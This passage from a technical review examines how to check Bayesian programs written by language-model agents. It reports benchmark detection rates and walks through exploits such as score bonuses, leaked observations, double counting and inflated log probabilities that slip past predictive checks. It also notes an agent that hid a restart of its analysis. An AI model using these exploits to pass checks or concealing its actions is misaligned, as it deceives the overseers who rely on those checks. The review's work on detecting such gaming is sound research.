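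Gelman also gives an example where the unadjusted check is useless. In it, 990 of a dataset's 1,000 values are missing, and the 10 observed values are clearly skewed. If the tester simulates the missing values from the fitted normal model and then checks the skewness of all 1,000, the check compares the model almost entirely with itself. An agent that imputes missing values before handing over the data would cause the same problem, perhaps without anyone noticing.

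Both sides would accept the tiny p-value for the helpline's variance as evidence against the Poisson model. They disagree mainly about moderate values. A p-value of 0.4 for a quantity that the model has a parameter for should count for very little as evidence that the model fits.

### Testing on data that the fit did not use

One remedy is to recalibrate the PPC's p-value. Hjort (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, simulates many datasets from the prior and the model, computes a p-value for each, and finds where the p-value from the real data falls among them. The recalibrated p-value is uniformly distributed when the model is correct. Because this method adds a second layer of simulation, it takes about as much computation as SBC.

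Uniform p-values alone don't make a check useful. Another method computes the p-value from a single posterior draw instead of averaging over all draws. By the argument behind SBC, a draw from the correct posterior relates to the data just as the true value does, so this p-value is uniform too. But in the normal model with a flat prior, the p-value for the mean is just a uniform random number, whatever the data are.

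*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) makes a similar point about recalibrated PPCs. In one theoretical setting with unlimited data, they fail to reject an incorrect model that a holdout check rejects with certainty. A *holdout predictive check* fits the model to one part of the data and simulates the other part, so no observation is used for both fitting and checking. However, fitting the model to less data can make some errors harder to detect.

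The result of a held-out check also depends on how the tester splits the data. In the earlier sequence of 80 heads followed by 20 tails, the coin model passed a PPC on the number of heads. If the tester fits the model to the first 50 flips, which are all heads, the model predicts about 49 heads in the next 50. The actual number is 30, which has a probability below one in ten million under the model. But a random split puts about 40 heads in each half, and the model passes again.

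*Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) reports that no earlier method was at once calibrated, quick to compute and applicable to any model. Leave-one-out checks are a popular compromise because each fit keeps nearly all the data. For each observation, the tester fits the model to all the others and computes the predicted probability of a value no higher than the one observed. If the model is well calibrated, these probabilities, called LOO-PIT values, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up at both ends, the predictions are too narrow.

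Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that LOO-PIT values aren't independent, because any two of the leave-one-out fits share almost all their data. The dependence is strongest when the model is flexible relative to the amount of data, and it makes standard tests reject too rarely. In simulations with correct models, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that should have rejected 5% of them rejected at most 0.2%.

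Their solution tests each value separately and converts its p-value pᵢ into

tan( (0.5 − pᵢ) π ).

If pᵢ is uniform, this number follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that dependence between the terms hardly affects the tail of their average. The test compares that average with the same Cauchy distribution. One version rejected between 4.7% and 5.2% of the correct models, close to the intended 5%.

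*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) starts from single posterior draws, which give exactly uniform values when the model is correct. To reduce the randomness, a tester can combine the results from many draws. In Tesso and Vehtari's simulations, the combined test rejected 6% to 11% of correct models. One possible reason is that the guarantee of uniform values assumes the true parameters are drawn from the model's prior, and in the simulations they were not.

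### Choosing a graph

Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the simulated data whenever possible, because a p-value doesn't show where a model goes wrong. They fitted a smooth, rising curve to death rates at ages 35 to 64 and got p-values of 10% and 6.3% from two versions of the same discrepancy. Neither would be very worrying, but a plot showed that the misfit was mostly at the older ages.

Plots can mislead too. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, found that popular default plots often hide the very feature an analyst needs to see. For counts of cockroaches caught in traps, the default smoothed curve spread probability over values between whole numbers and obscured a large spike at zero. They recommend choosing the plot by the type of data:

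| Data | Recommended plot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Quantile dot plot, with 100 dots that each represent 1% of the data | Shows jumps and spikes that a smoothed curve hides |
| Counts | Rootogram, which plots how often each count occurs on a square-root scale | Keeps rare counts visible |
| Yes or no | Calibration plot of predicted probabilities against observed frequencies | A bar chart matches for almost any model |

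Bar charts of yes-or-no data are nearly useless for checking a model, because a model with a single parameter can match the overall proportion perfectly. Säilynoja and colleagues show this with two models of whether a trap catches any cockroaches. One gives every trap the same probability and the other uses information about each trap, yet their bar charts show no clear difference. A calibration plot shows that the simple model doesn't distinguish between traps, and that the better one is underconfident when it predicts an empty trap. In another example, a calibration plot revealed an implementation error that wasn't visible in the bar chart.

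These defaults could easily mislead an AI agent that reads plots, like the one in BoxLM. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest that plotting software should test whether a plot represents the data properly and warn the user if it doesn't, which would help an agent as much as a person.

### The held-out log score

A PPC needs someone to choose a test statistic. The *held-out log score* avoids that choice by using the whole predictive distribution. For m held-out observations and S posterior draws, it is

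score = (1/m) Σᵢ log [ (1/S) Σₛ p(yᵢ | θₛ) ].

The inner average is the probability (or density) that the fitted model gives to observation yᵢ. A confident prediction scores high if it is right and very low if it is wrong.

No honest prediction can beat the true distribution on average, a result known as Gibbs' inequality. Let p*(y) be the true probability of each outcome and q(y) the model's prediction. Since log x is never more than x − 1,

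Σ p*(y) log [ q(y) / p*(y) ] ≤ Σ p*(y) [ q(y) / p*(y) − 1 ] = Σ q(y) − Σ p*(y) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The left side is the model's average score minus that of the true distribution, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. (For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.)

The proof depends on two conditions. First, the predicted probabilities must add up to one, or the final step no longer gives zero. Second, the number that enters the score must be q(y), so the checker has to compute it instead of accepting what the program reports. For the coin, the checker can ask for the probability of heads before each flip and take the logarithm itself. For the helpline, it can put the posterior draws of the daily rate into a trusted Poisson function.

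Suppose daily helpline calls follow a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a variance of 20. That distribution has an average log score of −2.67 nats per day, while a Poisson model with the correct mean averages −3.37. Over 50 held-out days, the expected difference is 35 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for the negative binomial over the Poisson.

But a checker can't judge a model from a score of −3.37 alone, because a low score may just mean that the data are noisy. The checker needs to compare that score with a rival model's. *Calibration, Not Compilation*, for example, rejects a program that scores more than 0.15 nats below a reference program. A held-out score also doesn't show what is wrong with the model, whereas the PPC pointed to the variance.

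### Leave-one-out scores without refitting

Holding out a fifth of a small dataset is expensive. Leave-one-out cross-validation instead predicts each observation from all the others, but doing it directly takes as many fits as there are observations. The usual shortcut needs only one fit to the full data. To imitate a fit without observation i, it gives each posterior draw the weight

wₛ = 1 / p(yᵢ | θₛ),

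so draws that explain yᵢ well count for less. This cancels the influence that yᵢ had on the posterior. The predicted probability of yᵢ is then the weighted average of p(yᵢ | θₛ).

The method becomes unreliable when a few draws get nearly all the weight. This happens if yᵢ strongly influenced the fit, because the sampler then produced few draws in the region where the posterior would lie without yᵢ. The standard software therefore replaces the largest weights with smoother values from a fitted Pareto distribution. Its shape parameter, *k-hat*, measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. A *k-hat* above 0.7 for an observation is a warning, and the analyst can then refit the model without that observation.

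The coaching-study program shows when to expect trouble. If `mu`, `tau` and the noise level σ are fixed, the true tail shape of the weights is

k = tau² / (tau² + σ²).

With `tau` = 5 and σ = 10, k is 0.2 and the shortcut works well. If `tau` exceeds about 15, k passes 0.7. Each school's effect then depends almost entirely on its own result, so the posterior with that result poorly approximates the posterior without it.

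RefineStat picks the program with the highest leave-one-out score among those that pass enough of its checks. Kanda and colleagues regard the score as unreliable if about 20% of the k-hat values exceed 0.7. But this reliability test is only one of RefineStat's seven checks, so a program can fail it and still be picked.

K-hat doesn't detect an inflated score either. Suppose a program returns its own log probabilities, as in *AutoStan*, and adds 100 to each. Every weight for a given observation shrinks by the same factor, so the relative weights and k-hat stay the same, but the leave-one-out score rises by 100 per observation.

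### Bonuses, double counting and leaks

A constant bonus changes neither the posterior draws nor the data that PyMC simulates, so posterior predictive checks can't detect it. It also doesn't change a held-out score that the checker computes from the draws, so the agent gains nothing on that score, but the checker won't discover the bonus. If the held-out score is instead a marginal likelihood that comes from running the program, as in the formal setup of Karwowski and colleagues, a bonus of ten points raises the score by ten.

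**Double counting** makes the posterior too confident but has little effect on predictions. Take the program with a noise level of 0.1 and give it 50 measurements:

| | Counted once | Counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the posterior for `mu` | 0.0141 | 0.0100 |
| Standard deviation of the next measurement | 0.1010 | 0.1005 |

Double counting makes the uncertainty about `mu` 29% too small but the predicted spread of the next measurement only 0.5% too small, because most of that spread is noise. Even with a single measurement, double counting worsens the score by only about 0.02 nats per prediction. This is a serious gap in predictive checks, since scientists usually report the interval for a parameter and not the prediction for the next data point.

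The poorly explored program has a similar problem. Its sampler misses small values of `tau`, but `tau` has little effect on the predicted result for a new school when the noise is 10. The standard deviation of that prediction is about 11.2 if `tau` is 5 and 10.05 if `tau` is 1. The predictions therefore hardly depend on whether the schools really differ, which may be the main question of the study.

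**A parameter bonus** shows up in these checks only if it pulls the predictions away from the data. After 80 heads in 100 flips, the bonus in the example program moves the average estimate of `p` from 0.794 to 0.800, which is too little for any check to detect. The exploit that pushes the fit onto an almost fair coin makes the model predict about 50 heads, so a posterior predictive check on the number of heads rejects it. The −10 log(p) exploit is harder to catch. After 80 heads in 100 flips, the model still predicts about 77 heads and passes, but after 8 heads in 10 flips, the bonus overwhelms the data and the model predicts almost no heads.

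The bonus sometimes makes a PPC result look better. After three heads in a row, the example program predicts another head with probability 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the honest program. Most three-flip datasets simulated from its posterior also have three heads, so it easily passes a PPC on the number of heads. Held-out flips do reveal the problem, because its log score is worse than the honest program's by an average of about 0.24 nats per flip if all coin biases were equally likely beforehand.

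**The leaked observation** can look perfect. The program uses each flip to predict itself, so every simulated dataset is an exact copy of the real one and all test statistics match. A person looking at the plots should be suspicious, because real simulations vary, but an automatic rule might miss the problem, depending on how it treats ties. If ties count as "at least as large", every p-value is exactly 1, and the rule in *Calibration, Not Compilation* rejects the program more or less by accident. If the rule splits ties evenly, every p-value is 0.5 and the program passes.

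Held-out data don't help if the checker passes the outcomes to the program along with the other inputs. The program copies each outcome, gives it probability one and gets a score of 0, the best possible for a normalised prediction of coin flips. The leave-one-out shortcut also fails, because every draw gets the same weight. The checker has to get the predictions before the program can see the outcomes.

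Even that doesn't protect against leaks in the data themselves. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will need intensive care, and one column records a drug that doctors give only in intensive care. The held-out data include the same column, so the model scores well on them. The error appears when someone uses the model on a patient who has just arrived.

### What predictions cannot reveal

A posterior predictive check misses features that no test statistic tracks. *Calibration, Not Compilation* gives the example of a program that uses a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1, as a probability where the correct model has a smooth S-shaped curve. The two often agree on the mean and spread of the outcomes, so the usual statistics don't reveal the error. A calibration plot of the predicted probabilities would be more likely to reveal it. Some systems therefore have a language model propose test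 statistics for each problem.

Predictions that are too wide can also pass, because they cover almost any data. For example, a degenerate coin program that ignores 100 flips and keeps its uniform prior for `p` predicts every number of heads from 0 to 100 with equal probability. If the real number is 80, the p-value is 0.21, and a threshold of 0.01 rejects the program only if nearly all the flips land the same way. The held-out score is better at detecting this problem. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the program scores −0.69 per flip, compared with −0.50 for the true probability.

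The same weakness affects some of the newer tests. When Tesso and Vehtari simulated data with lighter tails than the model's normal distribution, the power of their own tests fell to zero. Under-confidence is less dangerous than over-confidence in many applications, but an agent that has to pass a PPC could do so with an under-confident model.

Different causal structures can make identical predictions. Suppose `x` measures how much coaching a pupil receives and `y` is the pupil's test score, both on a standard scale, with a correlation of 0.6. These two programs describe the data equally well:

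```
# Coaching affects scores
x ~ normal(0, 1)
y ~ normal(0.6 * x, 0.8)

# Scores affect coaching
y ~ normal(0, 1)
x ~ normal(0.6 * y, 0.8)
```

The two programs give every pair of values exactly the same probability, so no posterior predictive check, held-out score or marginal likelihood can distinguish them, however many pupils the dataset contains. But they predict different effects if a school sets `x` to 2 for everyone. The average score rises to 1.2 under the first program and stays at 0 under the second.

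This matters especially for the world models in AI safety proposals, which must predict what will happen if an AI system takes an action. A model can predict passively collected data perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of actions. An experiment can distinguish between the two coaching programs. If the school sets coaching to 2 for 50 pupils, the programs' predicted averages differ by 1.2, and the standard error is less than 0.15.

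## Detection rates on programs written by language models

The number of faulty programs the tests catch depends on which faults language models produce. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng, Paisley and Zhao, June 2026) has the most detailed measurements. It covers programs with planted errors and programs that language models wrote from scratch. It also reports whether the test results help a language model repair a faulty program.

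### Two hundred planted errors

Xu and colleagues built 20 pairs of programs. One program in each pair matches how they generated the data, and the other contains a single error. The pairs cover 14 types of error in 10 families of model, and ten datasets per pair give 200 cases. Some of the pairs are:

| Correct program | Faulty version | Check that should detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression that estimates the noise level | Noise level fixed at 0.05 | Held-out score |
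| Regression on two predictors | One predictor missing | Held-out score |
| Negative binomial counts | Poisson counts | PPC on the standard deviation |
| Weibull survival times | Exponential survival times | PPC on the maximum and skewness |
| Time series in which each value depends on the last | Independent values | PPC on the correlation between neighbours |
| Non-centred hierarchical model | Centred version | R-hat and divergences |

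Two of the six example programs, the one with the wrong distribution and the one with the poorly explored posterior, closely resemble programs in the benchmark. The benchmark contains no double counting, score bonuses or leaked observations, and Xu and colleagues wrote none of its programs to deceive a checker, so its detection rates apply only to unintentional mistakes.

A program passes if it meets all four of these conditions:

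- Every posterior predictive p-value lies between 0.01 and 0.99.
- The average held-out log score is at most 0.15 nats below that of a reference program.
- R-hat is at most 1.05.
- The sampler reports at most 15 divergences.

This rule excludes SBC because it needs too many fits, but Xu and colleagues measured it separately. For comparison, they also ran unit tests, which check that a program compiles, runs and returns finite numbers of the right shape. Every faulty program in the benchmark passes these checks, so the unit tests' detection rate of 0% follows from the benchmark's design.

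### Detection with and without a reference program

The rule detected 88% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejected 2% of the correct ones. But it used the correct program as its reference for the held-out score, and someone who needs an agent to write the program wouldn't have that reference, so Xu and colleagues call 88% an upper bound. The table shows their results with weaker references, all at the same 2% rate of false alarms. The last two columns show estimates of how many of the programs that pass would still be faulty if 15% or 47% were faulty to begin with, which are the lowest and highest rates in the from-scratch study.

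| Reference for the held-out score | Faulty programs detected | Still faulty among passes (15% at the start) | Still faulty among passes (47% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; PPCs and sampler diagnostics only | 62% | 6% | 26% |
| A simple regression | 68% | 5% | 22% |
| Best result of a small automated model search | 78% | 4% | 17% |
| The correct program | 88% | 2% | 10% |

A program that passes is much more likely to be correct if it comes from a careful modeller than from a careless one. When a language model gets nearly half of its programs wrong and there is no reference program, about a quarter of the programs that pass are still faulty. These estimates assume that natural errors are as easy to detect as planted ones. The automated search is probably the most practical option, because it closes more than half of the gap between having no reference and having the correct program.

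The exact thresholds matter little. Moving the R-hat limit anywhere between 1.01 and 1.20 left the detection rate at 88%. Xu and colleagues also combined the checks into one continuous score by dividing each result by its threshold and taking the worst ratio. A faulty program got a worse score than a correct one 97% of the time. They then used half of the cases to choose a cut-off that gave 1% false alarms. Applied to the other half, this cut-off detected 80% of the faulty programs.

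### What each test contributed

| Test | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SBC | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| PPCs | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out score, against the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| PPCs and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| PPCs, sampler diagnostics and held-out score | 88% | 2% |

SBC flagged faulty and correct programs equally often, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. Almost all of the planted errors are mismatches between a program and the real data, which SBC never uses. SBC would have done much better on a benchmark full of double counting or broken samplers.

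The 6% for sampler diagnostics also depends on the mix of errors. The centred hierarchical program accounts for 10 of the 200 cases, or 5%, and few of the other errors make a posterior hard to sample, so the diagnostics could hardly have detected many more. They are still essential, because the other results depend on the sampler's draws. In an experiment by Kanda and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote a program with a leave-one-out score of −21.6, well above the −26.5 of the expert's program. But that score is meaningless because the draws were so bad, with an R-hat of 4.13, 1,634 divergences and an effective sample size of 4.

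PPCs miss errors that leave the overall distribution of the outcome intact. Suppose `y` is the sum of two predictors and noise, each with a variance of 1. A program that omits the second predictor attributes that predictor's effect to noise, so it estimates a noise variance of 2. Its simulated data have a total variance of 3, like the real data, and the mean and maximum also match. The held-out score detects this error because predictions that ignore a useful predictor are less precise. The score drops by ½ log 2, or about 0.35 nats per observation, more than twice the permitted 0.15.

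Both tests would miss the omission of a weaker predictor. Leaving out a predictor lowers the score by more than 0.15 nats per observation only if that predictor accounts for at least 26% of the variance that the others leave unexplained. A fixed limit per observation is too lenient for large datasets, where much smaller losses are clear evidence of a worse model. In a real example from Farhang and colleagues, an agent wrote programs that matched or beat the expert's predictive score on four of five standard datasets. On the largest, with radon measurements from 12,573 houses, the agent found structure in the data that the expert's program did not model, and its program scored 734 nats higher. That is only 0.06 nats per house, so the expert's program would pass the 0.15 limit even with the agent's program as the reference.

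PPCs and the held-out score complement each other. About a third of the faulty programs failed the held-out comparison and at least one other check. Another 26% failed only the held-out comparison, and 29% failed only a PPC or a sampler diagnostic. An agent or reviewer who relies on only one of these tests therefore misses over a quarter of the faulty programs that the full rule detects.

### Errors that were hard to detect

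The full rule detected only 26% of *link errors*, which are mistakes in how a program turns a sum of predictors into a probability or a rate. An example is using the cut-off straight line from the previous section, which often gives predictions close to those of the correct S-shaped curve.

The detection rate for *stochastic volatility* was 56%. In these data, the size of the random movements drifts over time, as it does in share prices, but the faulty program assumes that it stays constant. The mean, spread and ordinary correlation between neighbouring values can all look right. Large movements come in clusters, so the error shows up in the correlation between the absolute sizes of neighbouring movements. In a short series, the volatility may not drift far enough to produce visible clusters. Each pair has only about ten datasets, so the 56% is approximate.

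The rule detected a missing hierarchy 80% of the time. It can miss one when a program that treats all groups as identical makes predictions wide enough to cover the differences between groups.

A failed check also gives some indication of what went wrong. Xu and colleagues wrote a simple rule that guesses the type of error from the pattern of failures. For instance, too many zeros in the real data suggests zero-inflation, and a high R-hat suggests a poor parameterization. Among the 176 errors the tests detected, the rule's first guess was right 61% of the time, and one of its first two guesses was right 77% of the time. Most wrong guesses involved three types of error that all make the simulated data vary too little.

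### False alarms

The 2% false-alarm rate comes from only four of 200 correct programs, so given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. It is also a lower bound because the benchmark excludes mixtures and Bayesian neural networks, leaving only classical models with few parameters. False alarms should be more common on large spatial or neural models, which Xu and colleagues list as future work.

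Agents do write the kinds of model that the benchmark leaves out. In one *AutoStan* run, the agent correctly concluded that the data contained a small share of outliers and wrote a mixture to describe them, but the program had an R-hat of 1.52. Of the samplers that Zou and colleagues' system generated without validation, 15 passed the code checks but failed the runtime checks. Twelve of these were for four models: a Gaussian process, a changepoint model, a hidden Markov model and a mixture with no fixed number of components. No sampler for these four passed. When the system could revise its code in response to the checks, it produced passing samplers for all four, so many of the failures were probably faults in the code rather than false alarms. But Zou and colleagues say that telling the two apart automatically remains an open problem.

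Complex models can also make a test's result depend on the random seed. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) turned the advice in a popular statistics textbook into 17 automatic tests and applied them to 59 models, nearly all designed by human experts. They ran each of 123 combinations of model and test 200 times. Six combinations passed on some runs and failed on others, and all six involved complex models such as mixtures, hierarchical models and state-space models. This is encouraging for simple models, although a test that gives the same result on every run can still be wrong.

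At least in the neighbouring field of optimization, tests can be designed so that no correct program fails them. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, check programs that language models write for problems such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. Their tests change a number in the problem and solve it again. If a bigger budget makes the best plan worse, for example, the program must be wrong. None of the 326 correct programs failed. The tests detected 56% of the main types of planted error without a reference program, close to the 62% for Bayesian programs. An older method, which rejects a program if the answer changes too little, rejected 55% of the correct programs.

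The guarantee against false alarms depends on knowing what each number in the problem means. When a language model had to infer these meanings from the text, the tests also flagged many programs whose final answer was right, and only 23% of those flags pointed to a genuine defect. PPCs can't offer an equivalent guarantee for Bayesian programs, because a correct model occasionally produces strange data. Making false alarms rarer also means missing more errors.

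### Programs written from scratch

Planting errors makes it clear which programs are wrong, but language models might make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues therefore asked nine language models to write programs from descriptions that gave no hint about the right distribution. They used nine kinds of task, with five programs per task. They counted a program as misspecified if it predicted held-out data too poorly compared with a program known to match how the data were generated.

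| Language model | Programs that ran | Misspecified, of those that ran | Ran and not misspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 35% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 34% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 86% | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 79% | 27% | 58% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 100% | 24% | 76% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74% | 18% | 61% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 88% | 17% | 73% |
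| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 15% | 76% |

The unit tests flagged none of the misspecified programs. The most common faults were a wrong distribution, missing over-dispersion and a poor parameterization, which are also among the benchmark's planted faults. The overlap makes it more plausible that the benchmark's detection rates hold for real programs.

All nine language models now have newer successors, which may well do better, but newer versions aren't always an improvement. GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4.1, and Gemini-3.1-pro had a higher misspecification rate than Gemini-2.5-pro. The differences between models are uncertain because there are at most 45 programs for each. Since the definition of misspecification depends on prediction, a program that counted its data twice could appear in the last column as a success.

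Without extra constraints, only 10% to 11% of the PyMC programs written by small language models ran in experiments by Kanda and colleagues. RefineStat, which checks the validity of each statement as the model writes it, raised this to between 45% and 50%.

*StatABench* (2026) covers statistical analysis more broadly. Advanced agent systems scored only 62 out of 100 on its 30 open-ended modelling tasks. Most of the differences in performance came from statistical failures, such as choosing the wrong tool or misinterpreting a result.

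In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (September 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat an existing standard, non-Bayesian survival analysis using real clinical records of 7,802 eyes. They compared its results with those from the published code. Claude chose the right statistical method in all nine analysis plans it drafted, but a good plan didn't predict correct code. The same coding errors recurred in independent sessions that used the same interface. Agreement among three runs of an agent is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct, because the runs can share a mistake. In one run, the agent restarted the analysis after a crash and didn't disclose the restart.

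### Repairing the programs

Xu and colleagues then gave language models up to three attempts to repair each faulty program, and varied the feedback the models received. They tested the from-scratch programs and four planted errors that a programmer couldn't find from the code alone. The table shows the share of programs repaired.

| Feedback | Programs written from scratch | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
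| Results of the diagnostics | 84% | 46% |
| Review by another language model | 71% | – |
| General checklist of the Bayesian workflow | 63% | – |
| Summary of the data, and news that all unit tests passed | 46% | – |
| None | 46% | 36% |
| News that all unit tests passed | 36% | 27% |

The from-scratch results cover 98 programs written by the seven more capable language models. The planted-error results also include several small models, which lower the average. Diagnostic feedback beat every alternative by more than chance would explain, though the evidence is weakest for its lead over review by another language model (p = 0.029). That reviewer saw the program and a summary of the data, so it could often guess that a distribution was wrong, while the diagnostics measured how the fitted program differed from the data.

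In the planted-error results, the same tests guided the repairs and decided whether they had worked, so a language model could have changed a program just enough to pass. The from-scratch study largely avoids this problem by comparing the repaired program's score on held-out data with that of the known correct program. The agent therefore can't succeed merely by making a warning disappear, though an error that doesn't affect prediction would still go unnoticed.

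The pooled from-scratch figures also don't quite match the results for individual language models. The individual results imply fewer than 80 misspecified programs from the capable models, compared with 98 in the pool, and an average repair rate of roughly 20% after a passed unit test, compared with 36%. The pool may include extra runs. The methods at the top and bottom of the table are in the same order either way, so the mismatch affects the size of the differences more than the conclusion.

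Diagnostics help most when a language model can act on them but wouldn't find the repair without them. On the planted errors, GPT-5.1 repaired 4 of 12 programs without diagnostic feedback and 11 of 12 with it. GPT-5.5 repaired 10 of 12 either way. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, rarely repaired a program even when the diagnostics showed that the spread was wrong, because it didn't use this information to choose a distribution. Describing the diagnostic numbers in plain language raised a larger Qwen model's success rate from 33% to 50% but didn't help the small one.

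Feedback can also make a weak modeller repair fewer programs. GPT-4o-mini repaired 41% of its own misspecified programs with no feedback and only 18% with diagnostics. Gemini-3.1-pro's repair rate also fell with diagnostics, from 100% to 71%, but it had so few programs to repair that the difference could easily be chance.

### Why a passed unit test made repair less likely

A test that every program passes, right or wrong, gives no information about whether a program is right. If 30% of the programs that run are misspecified, then 30% of those that pass the unit tests are misspecified too. A careful reader would therefore ignore the result and repair as many programs as without it, but the language models repaired fewer. On the planted errors, only one of the two conditions led to a successful repair in 39 cases, and in 29 of those it was the condition without feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6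 made 9 repairs out of 12 without feedback and 3 with it.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to false confidence. When a language model is told that all tests passed, it treats the program as correct and leaves it unchanged. Their experiment measured repairs, not the reasons for them, but this explanation fits the data well. A request to repair a program suggests that something is wrong with it, and the report of passing tests contradicts that. Adding a summary of the data brought the repair rate back up to 46%, which also fits the explanation, since the language model could then compare its choice of distribution with the summary.

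Research on ordinary programming shows related effects. In *VIBEPASS* (2026), language models had to fix code known to be faulty. Their average success rate fell from 58.6% to 51.8% when they first had to write their own test. The cause there is probably different, since a wrong test misdirects the repair. Gemini-3 Flash succeeded about 71% of the time both with no test and with a test supplied from outside, but only 56% of the time with its own.

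*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) gave language models access to a compiler. With it, Llama 3.3 produced code that compiled in 99.9% of cases, but the number of correct solutions across the language models didn't change significantly. They fixed the errors the compiler reported, but a compiler doesn't check whether a program solves the right problem.

Unit tests and statistical checks detect almost entirely different faults. Jarma and colleagues demonstrated this with a standard tool that makes small changes to code, such as replacing a multiplication with a subtraction. They applied all 161 types of change the tool offers to working Bayesian models. Most of the 3,797 altered programs crashed, which any unit test would detect. Those that ran and passed the statistical tests gave practically the same distributions as before, so the tests had no statistical error to find. Most of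 the 17 tests rarely or never failed because of such a change, and the one that failed most often only checks the length of a vector. A system that builds models therefore needs both kinds of test, but it should tell the agent that passing a unit test means only that the code runs.

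## Checks that read the program: normalisation tests and restricted languages

The constant bonus passes all the workflow diagnostics because it changes neither the posterior draws nor the data simulated from them. It shows up only in the marginal likelihood the program reports and in the program's text. A checker can therefore test whether the reported probabilities add up to one, or search the text for anything that could prevent this.

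### Adding up the score over every dataset

When there are few possible datasets, a checker can simply compute M, the total of the program's marginal likelihoods over all of them. Karwowski and colleagues did this for their coin flips:

1. Fix everything the program receives apart from the observations, which here means the number of flips.
2. List every possible dataset. Three flips have eight.
3. Run the program on each dataset and record the log marginal likelihood.
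4. Convert the results to probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm. Flag the program if log M is more than 0.05 away from zero.

The honest coin program gives three heads a probability of 1/4, three tails 1/4, and each of the six mixed sequences 1/12. These add up to 1, so log M is 0. With the parameter bonus, three heads and three tails each score 12.3, and each mixed sequence scores 0.50. The total is 27.6 and log M is 3.3, although a single score of 0.50 looks unremarkable. The test also flags double counting, which gives a log M of −1.1.

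The test allows a tolerance of 0.05 because step 3 only estimates each marginal likelihood. A bonus of 0.04 nats would pass, so a pass doesn't certify that a program is exactly normalised. The test also covers only the number of flips the checker tried, so a test on three flips would miss a program that adds its bonus only when there are more than ten.

The checker therefore has to test datasets of the size that the agent's score will depend on, and this soon takes too long. Each extra flip doubles the number of datasets. At one second per run, ten flips take 17 minutes and twenty take 12 days. A hundred flips have about 10^30 possible sequences. A correct coin program gives the same score to all sequences with the same number of heads, which would leave only 101 cases to test, but the checker can't assume that an untrusted program does this.

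For continuous data, the sum becomes an integral, and approximating it by trying 20 values for each of eight measurements takes about 26 billion runs. Karwowski and colleagues avoided this in their regression experiment by testing the ratio behind the reward, which adds one held-out measurement at a time. They integrated the ratio over the possible values of that measurement alone. This replaces one eight-dimensional integral with eight one-dimensional ones, but it can't detect a constant bonus, which cancels in the ratio. The model also had only one parameter, so they could compute each marginal likelihood with another one-dimensional integral.

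Numerical integration can miss probability at extreme values. The log(sigma) − 1 exploit from the PyMC regression run has an infinite total, but integrating over sigma only up to about 14 would give a total close to 1, and the program would pass. In the later Stan experiment, the checker also flagged programs whose predictive density didn't fall towards zero for extreme outcomes, because their integrals can't be trusted.

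### Estimating the total by simulation

A theorem attributed to Alan Turing makes it possible to estimate M without listing every dataset. Under this theorem, the average *Bayes factor* (the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods) in favour of the false model is exactly 1. The statistician Jack Good suggested using this result to check calculations, and *A Good check on the Bayes factor* (Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers, 2024) turned his suggestion into a procedure.

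To apply it here, let r(y) be the probability of dataset y under a trusted model, and Z(y) the marginal likelihood that the untrusted program reports. If the checker simulates datasets from the trusted model, the average of Z(y)/r(y) is

Σ r(y) × Z(y)/r(y) = Σ Z(y) = M,

provided that the trusted model gives every dataset some probability. The proof takes one line, but the average can converge very slowly.

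With 100 flips, M is still 27.6 for the program with the parameter bonus. If the trusted model draws a new probability of heads between 0 and 1 for each dataset, a thousand simulations estimate M with a standard error of about 4, which is small enough to expose the bonus easily. If the trusted model flips a fair coin instead, nearly all the simulated datasets have between 35 and 65 heads, but most of the excess is on sequences that are nearly all heads or nearly all tails. The estimate is then typically about 1.3 for the program with the bonus and about 0.3 for the program without it, so the wrong program looks closer to normalised.

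Sekulovski and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they simulated long sequences from a fair coin, the average settled on values other than 1, even with 100,000 datasets. They concluded that the check works better when the data come from the more flexible of the two models.

Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025) are more critical of the check in *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation*. Even for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means only 2 apart, it needs over 5,000 simulations to bring the standard error below 0.1. An average far above 1 is conclusive evidence of an error, but an average below 1 may just mean that the rare, enormous ratios haven't come up yet. They also note that the check missed a slight mismatch between the simulated data and the model in two of Sekulovski and colleagues' examples.

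*Optimality of the Half‑Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (2026) reduces the problem by using square roots. The checker averages √(Z/r) over data from the trusted model and √(r/Z) over data simulated from the program under test. For a normalised program, the two averages are equal in the long run. A constant bonus of c multiplies the first average by e^(c/2) and divides the second by the same factor, so their ratio is e^c, which is M. The paper proves that the variance of this check stays bounded for any two models.

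Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner prefer to treat the choice between two models as a prediction:

1. Pick the program under test or a trusted rival at random, and simulate a dataset from it.
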